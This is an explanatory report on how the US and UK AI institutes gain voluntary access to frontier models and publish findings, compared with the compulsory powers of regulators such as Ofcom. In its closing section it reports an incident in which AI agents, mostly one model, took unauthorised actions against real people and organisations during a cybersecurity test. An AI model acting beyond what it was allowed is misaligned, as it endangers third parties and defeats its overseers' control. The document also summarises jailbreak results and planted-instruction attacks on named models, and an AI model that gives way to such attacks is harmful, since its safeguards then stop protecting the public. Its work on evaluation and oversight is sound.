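# Voluntary model access and compulsory information powers in the review of frontier AI

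## What a reviewer needs before it can report on an AI model

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Government bodies in Britain and the United States test some of these models, with the developers' permission, for dangerous abilities, often before the public can use them. Regulators of nuclear plants, medicines and banks, by contrast, have the legal power to demand records, and the law punishes firms that refuse or lie. Can a reviewer that needs a company's goodwill to see a model publish bad news about it, and would legal compulsion help?

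Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or the US institute), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

### What developers release and what testers do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images and other data over weeks or months. In post-training, it refines the model, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, until tests show the behaviour it wants. It then builds the model into a system by adding a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several. The public usually uses the system through an app,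 or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send it questions. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the copies cannot be recalled.

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of a model before release, and pre-deployment access is a reviewer's use of the model at that stage. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several testing methods. Some are automated, such as question sets that a second AI model marks against an expert's rubric, or security exercises in which the model must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer. Others need people. Specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and trials measure whether volunteers do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. The institute considers the science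 too young for a good result to serve as a certificate.

### Why the public product is not enough

Most outside assessment relies on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A tester can wait for a model's release and open an account. But if the product refuses to help with a dangerous pathogen, the tester can't tell from the transcript whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and a safeguard blocked the answer.

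The difference matters because safeguards fail. Users find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get round them. Testers therefore ask for reduced safeguards, meaning a version with some refusals or misuse filters switched off, and sometimes for a "helpful-only" model that never went through training to refuse harmful requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes the case for testing with and without protection, since only the unprotected version gives an estimate of what a successful attacker could do. Developers do hand such versions over. They do so "frequently" for the US institute, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US institute's parent agency.)

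Public accounts also cap the number of questions a user may send, which makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model gives dangerous help once in a thousand independent attempts, a tester who makes 300 attempts has about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Cutting that chance to 5 per cent takes roughly 3,000 attempts. Deeper access can shorten the search. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "black-box" for access that allows only questions and answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view inside the model. It may include log-probabilities, which record how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, so that a tester can estimate the probability of an answer without waiting for it to appear. It may also include fine-tuning, which is brief further training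 that can bring out an ability that prompting missed. "White-box" access gives a full view of the model's internal computations.

A reviewer also needs enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got a week or less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company-by-company table that draws heavily on developers' own survey answers, lists more than two weeks for at least one tester of GPT-5 and more than three for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the UK institute's planning figures, the lightest, fully automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. Full expert probing takes several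 weeks. A tester with one week can therefore find the obvious problems but will struggle to repair a broken test and run it again. If the window is long, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the tester may end up describing a version that nobody will use.

Some of what a tester needs is in the developer's files. Internal test results let an outsider check whether its own results are plausible. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was useful, but METR still had to take the company's word for it. Testers also have a better idea where to probe if they know how much of the training data concerned subjects with both civilian and military uses. The UK institute also wants regular technical discussions with the staff who evaluated the model. Other relevant facts, such as whether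 a manager overruled a warning, can't be discovered by prompting the model. Brundage and colleagues go further and ask for staff interviews and governance records, because they argue that risk also comes from how a company guards its models, uses them internally and makes decisions.

Developers have reasons to withhold some of this. A tester's notes on defeating a filter would help an attacker who stole them, and log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Supervising outsiders takes staff time and may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues think that methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire, can probably contain these risks. That seems plausible for documents but is less clear for white-box access, which they rate as both the most informative kind of access and the most dangerous to trade secrets.

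### Permission and compulsion

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that outside evaluation of frontier models typically happens when the developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the work. Government reviewers usually rely on access agreements, under which a developer voluntarily lets a reviewer test its models. The US AI Safety Institute's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, were memoranda of understanding.

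A memorandum of understanding is a formal statement of what two parties intend to do together. The US Food and Drug Administration, which signs many of them, classes them as non-binding and uses a different name for arrangements that set legal terms and under which payment is expected. Under English law, a memorandum creates no legal obligations except where its text expressly says so, according to the University of Cambridge's *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU)*. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding, and people often guess wrongly. A party to a non-binding memorandum "can just walk away without legal consequences", according to the University of Toronto's legal office.

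Breaking a non-binding memorandum normally carries no penalty, because the parties took on no obligations that a court could enforce. A developer that sends its model late, or not at all, may suffer some embarrassment. If there is also a binding non-disclosure agreement, the developer can still stop sharing without penalty, but the reviewer can be sued for disclosing what the agreement covers.

A compulsory information power is a legal power to demand documents, answers, entry or testing, with a penalty for refusal. Britain's Online Safety Act supplies a full specimen. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act against services such as social media and search engines, and Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains how the parts work:

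- Demands for documents and data. Ofcom can send a notice to anyone who appears to have the information it needs, and can require the recipient to generate new information or perform a test. Commercial confidentiality is no excuse for withholding an answer, though legal privilege is.
- Entry. Ofcom can inspect business premises on seven days' notice. If it suspects a breach and, for example, the firm has already turned inspectors away, it can ask a magistrate for a warrant, arrive unannounced, use reasonable force and seize equipment.
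- Questioning. Ofcom can require certain people connected with a service to attend an interview. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, can summon witnesses and examine them under oath, as FTC (2025) sets out in a summary of its authority.
- A duty of accuracy. A firm that answers an Ofcom notice must make sure the answer is accurate in all material respects. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a crime.
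- A sanction. Ofcom can fine a firm up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and some offences carry prison.

Regulators with such powers still rely on cooperation much of the time. Ofcom says that it often benefits from information that firms volunteer. But when it plans to base a decision on that information, it generally expects to use its statutory powers to confirm that the information is accurate and complete. A reviewer working under a memorandum has no equivalent power. It can ask a developer whether it has received all the internal results, but the developer faces no legal risk under the memorandum itself if it falsely says yes.

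The law can also take a milder approach, leaving a firm free to refuse but attaching a serious consequence to refusal. Companies planning a large US merger have no duty to answer the FTC's "second request" for documents, but they may not complete the merger until they do.

### Obtaining, acting and publishing

A body that can obtain information may have no authority to act on it by blocking a release, imposing a fine or ordering a recall. Publishing the information is a third power, and the one that matters most to people outside the company and the government.

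An adverse finding is a reviewer's conclusion that a named product or firm is less safe, or less honest about safety, than the firm wants the public to believe. Publication control is the power to delay, edit or block the release of a reviewer's findings. A firm or a reviewer can hold this power, or a statute can govern it.

In this invented example, three bodies each hold only one of the three powers. A developer called Marlow is about to release a model that, in Marlow's own unpublished tests, guided a novice through an attack on a waterworks. A records inspectorate can compel Marlow to hand over the tests. It reads them and sees the danger, but it must by law keep them secret and has no say over the release. A licensing board can stop the release, but it rules only on what Marlow chooses to submit, which does not include the tests, and it may not publish the file. A university laboratory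 can publish anything it likes, but it has to wait for the public version. That version refuses to answer its questions, and the laboratory reports that it found no cause for concern. The model stays on sale even though all three bodies have done their jobs.

Existing institutions split the powers in similar ways. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for release decisions, so it cannot act directly on what it learns. The FTC uses separate provisions of its statute to demand written reports, publish parts of them in the public interest and enforce the law. It can also demand reports for a general study with no enforcement purpose.

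Ofcom can compel firms to provide information, but the law forbids it to disclose information about a particular business without consent, except for defined purposes, and makes wrongful disclosure a crime. Because statute already protects this information, Ofcom sees no general need to sign non-disclosure agreements. Ofcom decides for itself what counts as confidential, and it may disclose material where its online safety functions require it, so a firm can put its case but cannot veto disclosure.

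AI developers usually have more control over what outside testers report. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, OpenAI's testers worked under non-disclosure agreements before release and needed approval to publish that work, although METR published a full report on GPT-5. Google DeepMind's testers gave the company their analyses and data, and company staff wrote the reports. The Chinese developer Z.ai said its evaluators could publish without approval once the model was released.

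A company can review a report on its model without censoring it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a check for confidentiality and accuracy, and an accuracy check is useful because reviewers do make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. They also point out that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, so outsiders usually cannot tell when a correction has gone too far.

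### Five questions for any reviewer

The same questions can be put to an AI institute that works by invitation and to a nuclear, drug or bank regulator:

1. Who starts a review? The developer may invite it, the reviewer may choose its own target, or a set event such as an application may trigger it.
2. What can the reviewer demand? The answer may stop at the model, or extend to files, premises and people.
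3. What follows refusal or falsehood? A reviewer with a remedy for silence may have none for a misleading answer.
4. Who has publication control?
5. What has happened to bad news in practice?

A reader can answer most of the questions on the list from the statutes and agreements, where the agreements are public, but not the last. The record on that question is hard to interpret because suppressed findings seldom become public. If a reviewer has never published an adverse finding, the products may have been sound, its tests may have been too shallow, or it may have found something and not reported it.

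## The US institute's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

When the US institute opened in early 2024, it had no right to see any company's model. It got access that August by signing a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST announced that each memorandum would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute would work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

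The UK institute had already tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 launch and shared the results with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the new agreements. In the same week, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that OpenAI opposed. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that a company that violated the bill would face penalties, whereas the agreements were not legally binding.

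NIST did not publish the memoranda with the announcement, and no copy seems to have come out since, through a freedom-of-information request or otherwise. Outsiders therefore don't know what the institute promised to keep confidential, or for how long. They don't know whether the companies may read draft reports and, if so, whether they may contest the conclusions or only correct errors. They also don't know whether a company must give notice before withdrawing, or whether the institute may publish tests it ran before the company left. The term "major" has no public definition either. If a developer may decide for itself which models are major, it can withhold one without breaking its promise.

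### No power to compel, and a duty of secrecy

The institute's mandate reflects its place in a measurement and standards agency. Its duties include making "voluntary agreements" with developers, leading unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the institute's newest name. None of these duties gives it the power to demand a model, block a release or fine anyone. The executive order of June 2026 did not change this. It disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

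The Trade Secrets Act limits what the institute may reveal by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act covers what officials learn by examining something as well as what a company gives them, so a tester who worked out how an unreleased model's filters operate could not publish the finding without legal authority. It is less clear whether the Act covers a test score alone. The score is the government's own measurement, but a company could argue that its rivals would learn something valuable from a score for an unannounced product.

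Stricter rules apply where a federal laboratory and a company use a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The Stevenson-Wydler Act forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. It also lets the laboratory's director withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. The institute does sign CRADAs, and NIST lists one with the non-profit OpenMined. But NIST has described its deals with developers only as memoranda or agreements, so it is unclear whether the five-year rule applies to them.

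These laws allow some publication, because a company can consent to it and much of what a tester finds is not a trade secret. The institute showed this in its first few months of testing.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each company saw the findings before it released its model. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* four weeks later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* 13 days later.

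The institutes say only that they had access for "a limited period". For Claude, staff ran a first version of each test on practice tasks, checked the results for signs that a fault in the set-up was holding the model back, fixed what they found and then ran the full set (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In many tests the model worked as an agent, using software that let it run commands on a simulated computer, see the result and choose its next step.

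Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several that were already public. The summaries give these main results:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public security challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level security challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
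| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small given the number of tasks. On the 40 security challenges, a score of 32.5 per cent means 13 solved and 35 per cent means 14. The institutes measure uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For a score of 32.5 per cent on 40 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a difference of one challenge means very little. The o1 result is a bit more interesting because the model solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

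The table's figure for o1 on the British apprentice-level challenges is doubtful. The o1 summary gives 36 per cent, but the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 per cent, which would put o1 level with the best comparison model instead of ten points behind.

Only the US institute has published its biology results. Claude did worse than human experts on most multiple-choice research questions, but with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute tested both models in biology but said each time, without giving a reason, that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

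The tests also found that Claude's safeguards were vulnerable to jailbreaks. The UK institute reused a jailbreak it had built against the previous version of the model, without changing it. On a public set of harmful requests, Claude complied with 77.8 per cent at the first attempt and 97.8 per cent within five attempts. The institute also found that a simple template raised Claude's compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent when it was working as an agent. US testers had a second AI model grade answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98 per cent of answers scored 1, but with any of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

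The jailbreak results for Claude come close to an adverse finding about a partner, published under a voluntary agreement. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, described them as "significant shortcomings that raise alarming questions". US AISI and UK AISI were much calmer. They said the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other public systems, noted that developers have other defences against misuse, and warned readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The comparison with other systems was fair, since jailbreaks worked on most models in 2024. For the same reason, Anthropic's customers could learn little from the finding about how Claude differed from its competitors.

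The institutes published no safeguards results for o1. They do not explain why, but a likely reason is that the version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release, so a jailbreak test would have measured an unfinished product. That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around these faults, but said that a better-adjusted version might score higher and that they made no claims about other versions. A reviewer that can't choose which version it receives has to include such caveats, which limit how far its findings apply to the released product.

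### New names and new terms

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. It stayed inside NIST, which told its advisers that CAISI was now "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). CAISI still relied on voluntary agreements for access to models.

The institute changed how it reported on its partners. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced in September 2025 that the institute, jointly with its UK counterpart, had helped both companies to "identify security issues" in their systems. NIST did not say what the issues were, but referred readers to blog posts in which the companies described the improvements they had made. Computer-security researchers often let a vendor repair a flaw before they publish it, so the delay is unremarkable. But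 researchers usually then publish their own account, whereas NIST left that to the companies.

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, identifies the earlier agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the new agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed among their purposes, but does not mention informing the public. As in 2024, it did not release the text of the agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether the renegotiation widened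 or narrowed the institute's freedom to publish.

After President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", the institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month Trump also announced a pact in which the heads of large AI companies accepted outside audits of their controls. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the results.

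### What the institute has published

By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but far fewer are public. The count below runs to early December 2026 and excludes papers on testing methods. It is based on NIST's list of publications and on individual reports.

| Published | Model | Developer | Agreement with the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
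| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Anthropic | Yes |
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | None announced |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | No |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | No |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | No |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | No |
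| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | No |

Six of these nine publications had appeared when NIST gave its figure of more than 40 evaluations. If each counts as one evaluation, the institute had published at most 15 per cent of its evaluations. The true share is uncertain because NIST has not defined an evaluation and its publications list is incomplete. The list omits the Kimi K2 report, for example, and its entry on GLM-5.3 is only a fragment. The institute has published full evaluations of two models from companies that had signed agreements, both in 2024, and all the evaluations it has published since then have been of Chinese models. A missing report or two would not change this pattern.

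The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama model on arithmetic, reading and multilingual knowledge, which hardly counts as a safety review. NIST says the aim was to learn how to run tests jointly rather than to produce new results.

### Two ways of reporting

The contrast between NIST's public accounts of American and Chinese models was sharpest in September 2025. On the 25th NIST described its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic without naming any flaws. Five days later it published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the press release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The institute had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built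 on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results a year earlier had been about as bad in absolute terms, at 78 per cent on one attempt and 98 per cent within five. The two sets of figures come from different requests and different jailbreaks, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that much of the difference was in how the results were presented. Some of that difference in presentation was justified, because a large gap between competitors is more newsworthy than a weakness they share. In 2024 the whole industry had Claude's weakness, while by 2025 the best American models resisted an attack that DeepSeek's did not. However, the comments about dominance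 and dangerous foreign AI go well beyond what a jailbreak test can show.

Later reports on Chinese models are more measured. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American models, and that it was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model resisted every publicly available hijacking attack the institute tried. It also reports that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

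In these reports, the institute checks the developer's own claims, which it does not do in its summaries of the Claude and o1 tests. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months earlier. The institute's own set, which it had fixed before it saw any results, put the model level with one released eight months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the institute measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Findings that a company has overstated its product are directly adverse to it, and the institute has published none about an American partner.

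The institute's reports on Chinese models use American models for comparison. For its report on GLM-5.2, the institute ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards disabled, so it was using privileged access to its partners' models. On a test of building exploits from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent of the available points, GPT-5.5 about 41 per cent, Opus 4.8 about 38 per cent and GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent. The institutes introduced such tests in 2024 to measure how far a model might help an attacker. By that measure, Mythos Preview's score is the most worrying. The report instead treats the scores as a competition, describing GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

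### Why the reports differ

The institute's dependence on voluntary access may explain the pattern since 2025. Anthropic or OpenAI could stop sending models if the institute embarrassed them, while DeepSeek provides no access that it could withdraw. But dependence did not stop the institute from publishing the jailbreak figures in the Claude report, even though Anthropic could have withdrawn access in November 2024 too. Dependence may still have influenced the report's gentle wording or the decision not to repeat the exercise.

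The institute's orders explain more of the record in the table. The AI Action Plan directs the institute to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, but to work with American developers to protect them from security risks. An official who followed both instructions would produce roughly this record even if no company had ever threatened to leave. The timing also fits, because all of the reports on Chinese models date from after the institute's mission changed in 2025. But an order to publish on China does not forbid publishing on American companies, so the orders can't fully explain the institute's silence about them.

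Open weights make publication easier. The institute downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without asking Z.ai for anything or learning any of its secrets. But open weights can't be the whole explanation either. Once a closed American model is on sale, the institute can test it through the paid service, like any customer, and the scores in its reports on Chinese models show that it does. The institute also didn't always wait for weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the model's weights as still to come. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institutes found that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

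Security concerns probably explain some of the missing reports. The government has good reason not to publish a method for getting dangerous biological advice out of an unreleased model, and results from classified testing will stay classified. Trade-secret laws are a separate obstacle for products that a company has not announced. But neither reason applies to models that have been on sale for months, and neither rules out publishing a short summary without the dangerous details, as the two institutes did in 2024.

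For American models already on the market, the remaining explanations are the institute's mission and its dependence on developers for access, which are hard to distinguish. An agency whose job is to be industry's main contact in government has reason to stay on good terms with companies whether or not it fears losing access. The best test would be an American open-weight model from a developer with no agreement, since the institute would need no permission and would have no access to lose. If it reported on such a model as bluntly as it did on DeepSeek, dependence would look like the better explanation for its silence about partners. The closest recorded case is the 2024 Llama exercise, which did not test safety.

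## The UK institute's access to unreleased models

The UK government asked developers for early access more than a year before the US institute signed its first memoranda. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not say which models the government would get or how long before release. A company could arguably have kept that promise by giving officials priority access to models already on sale.

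A second promise followed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed that governments would have a role in testing new models before and after release. *Safety first?* (2024), a commentary from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had made a firmer commitment before the summit to give the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models. A role in testing did not give governments a right to obtain a model, and this mattered as soon as a company withheld one.

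Later documents did not turn these promises into a right. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety that committed their institutes to develop tests together. No developer was a party to it, so it gave Britain no claim on any developer's models. Britain then signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. These mostly concern the use of AI in public services, science and the economy. Their passages on the institute provide for joint research and shared technical information, but don't promise the institute access to each new model before release.

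The UK institute, AISI, lists "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and privileged access to companies' development methods among its strengths. It has not published the terms on which companies grant either kind of access.

### Companies that held back

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know which tests the institute would run, how long they would take and what would follow if it found a risk. The last question is hard to answer under a voluntary arrangement, because the institute can't order a company to fix a fault or delay a launch. But if a company releases a model despite a warning, the record of that warning could embarrass it later, perhaps in court, so it would want to agree beforehand on who may see it. Neither side has disclosed whether or how they resolved this.

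Two months later Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the UK institute early access. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the number at three out of four. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Google DeepMind, however, said that the UK institute had access to some of its most capable models. Developers may also have been slow to give access rather than unwilling, since the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June.

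The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised Politico's findings in a report that Computer Weekly covered. The committee asked the institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, what it had broadly found and whether it had requested changes, according to *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A list of the tested models would have shown which companies had none tested before release.

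The next dispute was over Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled "experimental", without first giving it to the institute. The public learned this only in August. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Google confirmed to reporters that the institute had received the model after release. Google maintained that it had kept its commitments, and it had an arguable case. Companies agreed in Seoul to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text mentions testing by a company's home government, which for Google is the American one. The British government had known for months whether it received the model before release, but the confirmation came from Google.

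### No running commentary

Google gave the institute Gemini 3 before its release later that year. An MP then asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, declined to say. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it has received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

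The minister's policy of not commenting on any company hides refusals. Suppose that three developers send their new models and a fourth declines. If the minister named the three, he would reveal the fourth's refusal. Under the policy, the three can still advertise their cooperation, but the fourth can keep quiet, and its refusal becomes public only through a leak or a persistent journalist.

Before a launch, the commercial reason for silence is sound, since naming a model would reveal that it exists and roughly when it will go on sale. That reason mostly no longer applies to models that are already public, which were the ones the MP had asked about. The security reason may last longer, because an attacker might like to know which models nobody in government has examined. Either way, the policy harms the institute, because embarrassment is almost the only penalty for refusing to cooperate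 with a voluntary scheme and the government has chosen not to use it.

Ministers do make exceptions. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among recent releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He did not mention xAI or Meta, the other two companies in the January question, and nobody on the committee asked about them.

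### What the institute has published

The UK government founded the institute on the view that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, according to another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). The public can link only a small part of that work to a named product.

AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced the institute's first test results in May 2024. They covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. The models were all on public sale, so the institute needed nobody's permission to test them, but it still referred to them by colours instead of their names. It can't have done this for fear of losing access to those models, though it may well have worried about access to the next ones, when several companies had yet to give it any.

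The institute named the models it tested that winter, when it and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A year later, its Frontier AI Trends Report went back to describing the industry as a whole, without grading each company's product. The institute's testers had defeated the safeguards of every system they tried, as an MP pointed out to Narayan in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the speakers had not yet had a chance to correct. The whole industry shared this weakness, as it had with the Claude jailbreaks of 2024, so a company could easily accept the finding.

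The institute passes other findings to the developers. When it published its results on safeguards, Narayan told Computer Weekly that it finds vulnerabilities and fixes them with developers before wide use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. If the companies did fix them all, private reporting probably protected the public better than an early announcement would have. Outsiders can't check whether they did, because they don't know which models had the flaws or how many of those models were released with them.

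Published results that named the model became more common in 2026. In April the institute published its own evaluation of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks, and in July it and the US institute issued their preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A high hacking score is a warning, but it also shows that the product is capable, so a developer has less reason to resent it than a report of broken safeguards.

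Other results reach the public through safety cards (also called system cards), in which developers describe the tests of a new model. Because the developer writes the card, it has a large say in how much of the institute's work the public sees, unless the institute also publishes its own account.

In July, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised two of the unflattering details in the safety cards at the Business and Trade Committee. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration worked. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had only interim results from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed the suggestion that the institute had failed to evaluate these models, pointing to the safety cards and offering to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations". Both men may be right, since a tester can run many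 tests without seeing the version that customers will use, as happened with o1 in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned that year of a "bait-and-switch", though the same thing can happen without deception if a company is still working on the safeguards when the testers' time runs out.

### The incident report of August 2026

The clearest case of the institute publishing bad news about companies it depends on came in August 2026, when AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute ran the test 122 times, using seven models, and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. It named the models responsible, attributing 17 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting harm, but it called the behaviour "possible,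 sustained, and new" and said that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

The institute named two of the models, although it had withheld names before, and gave enough detail for a rough comparison. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). The difference is less informative than it looks because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. The institute's summary doesn't name the other five models, so readers can't tell which companies' models took no unauthorised action.

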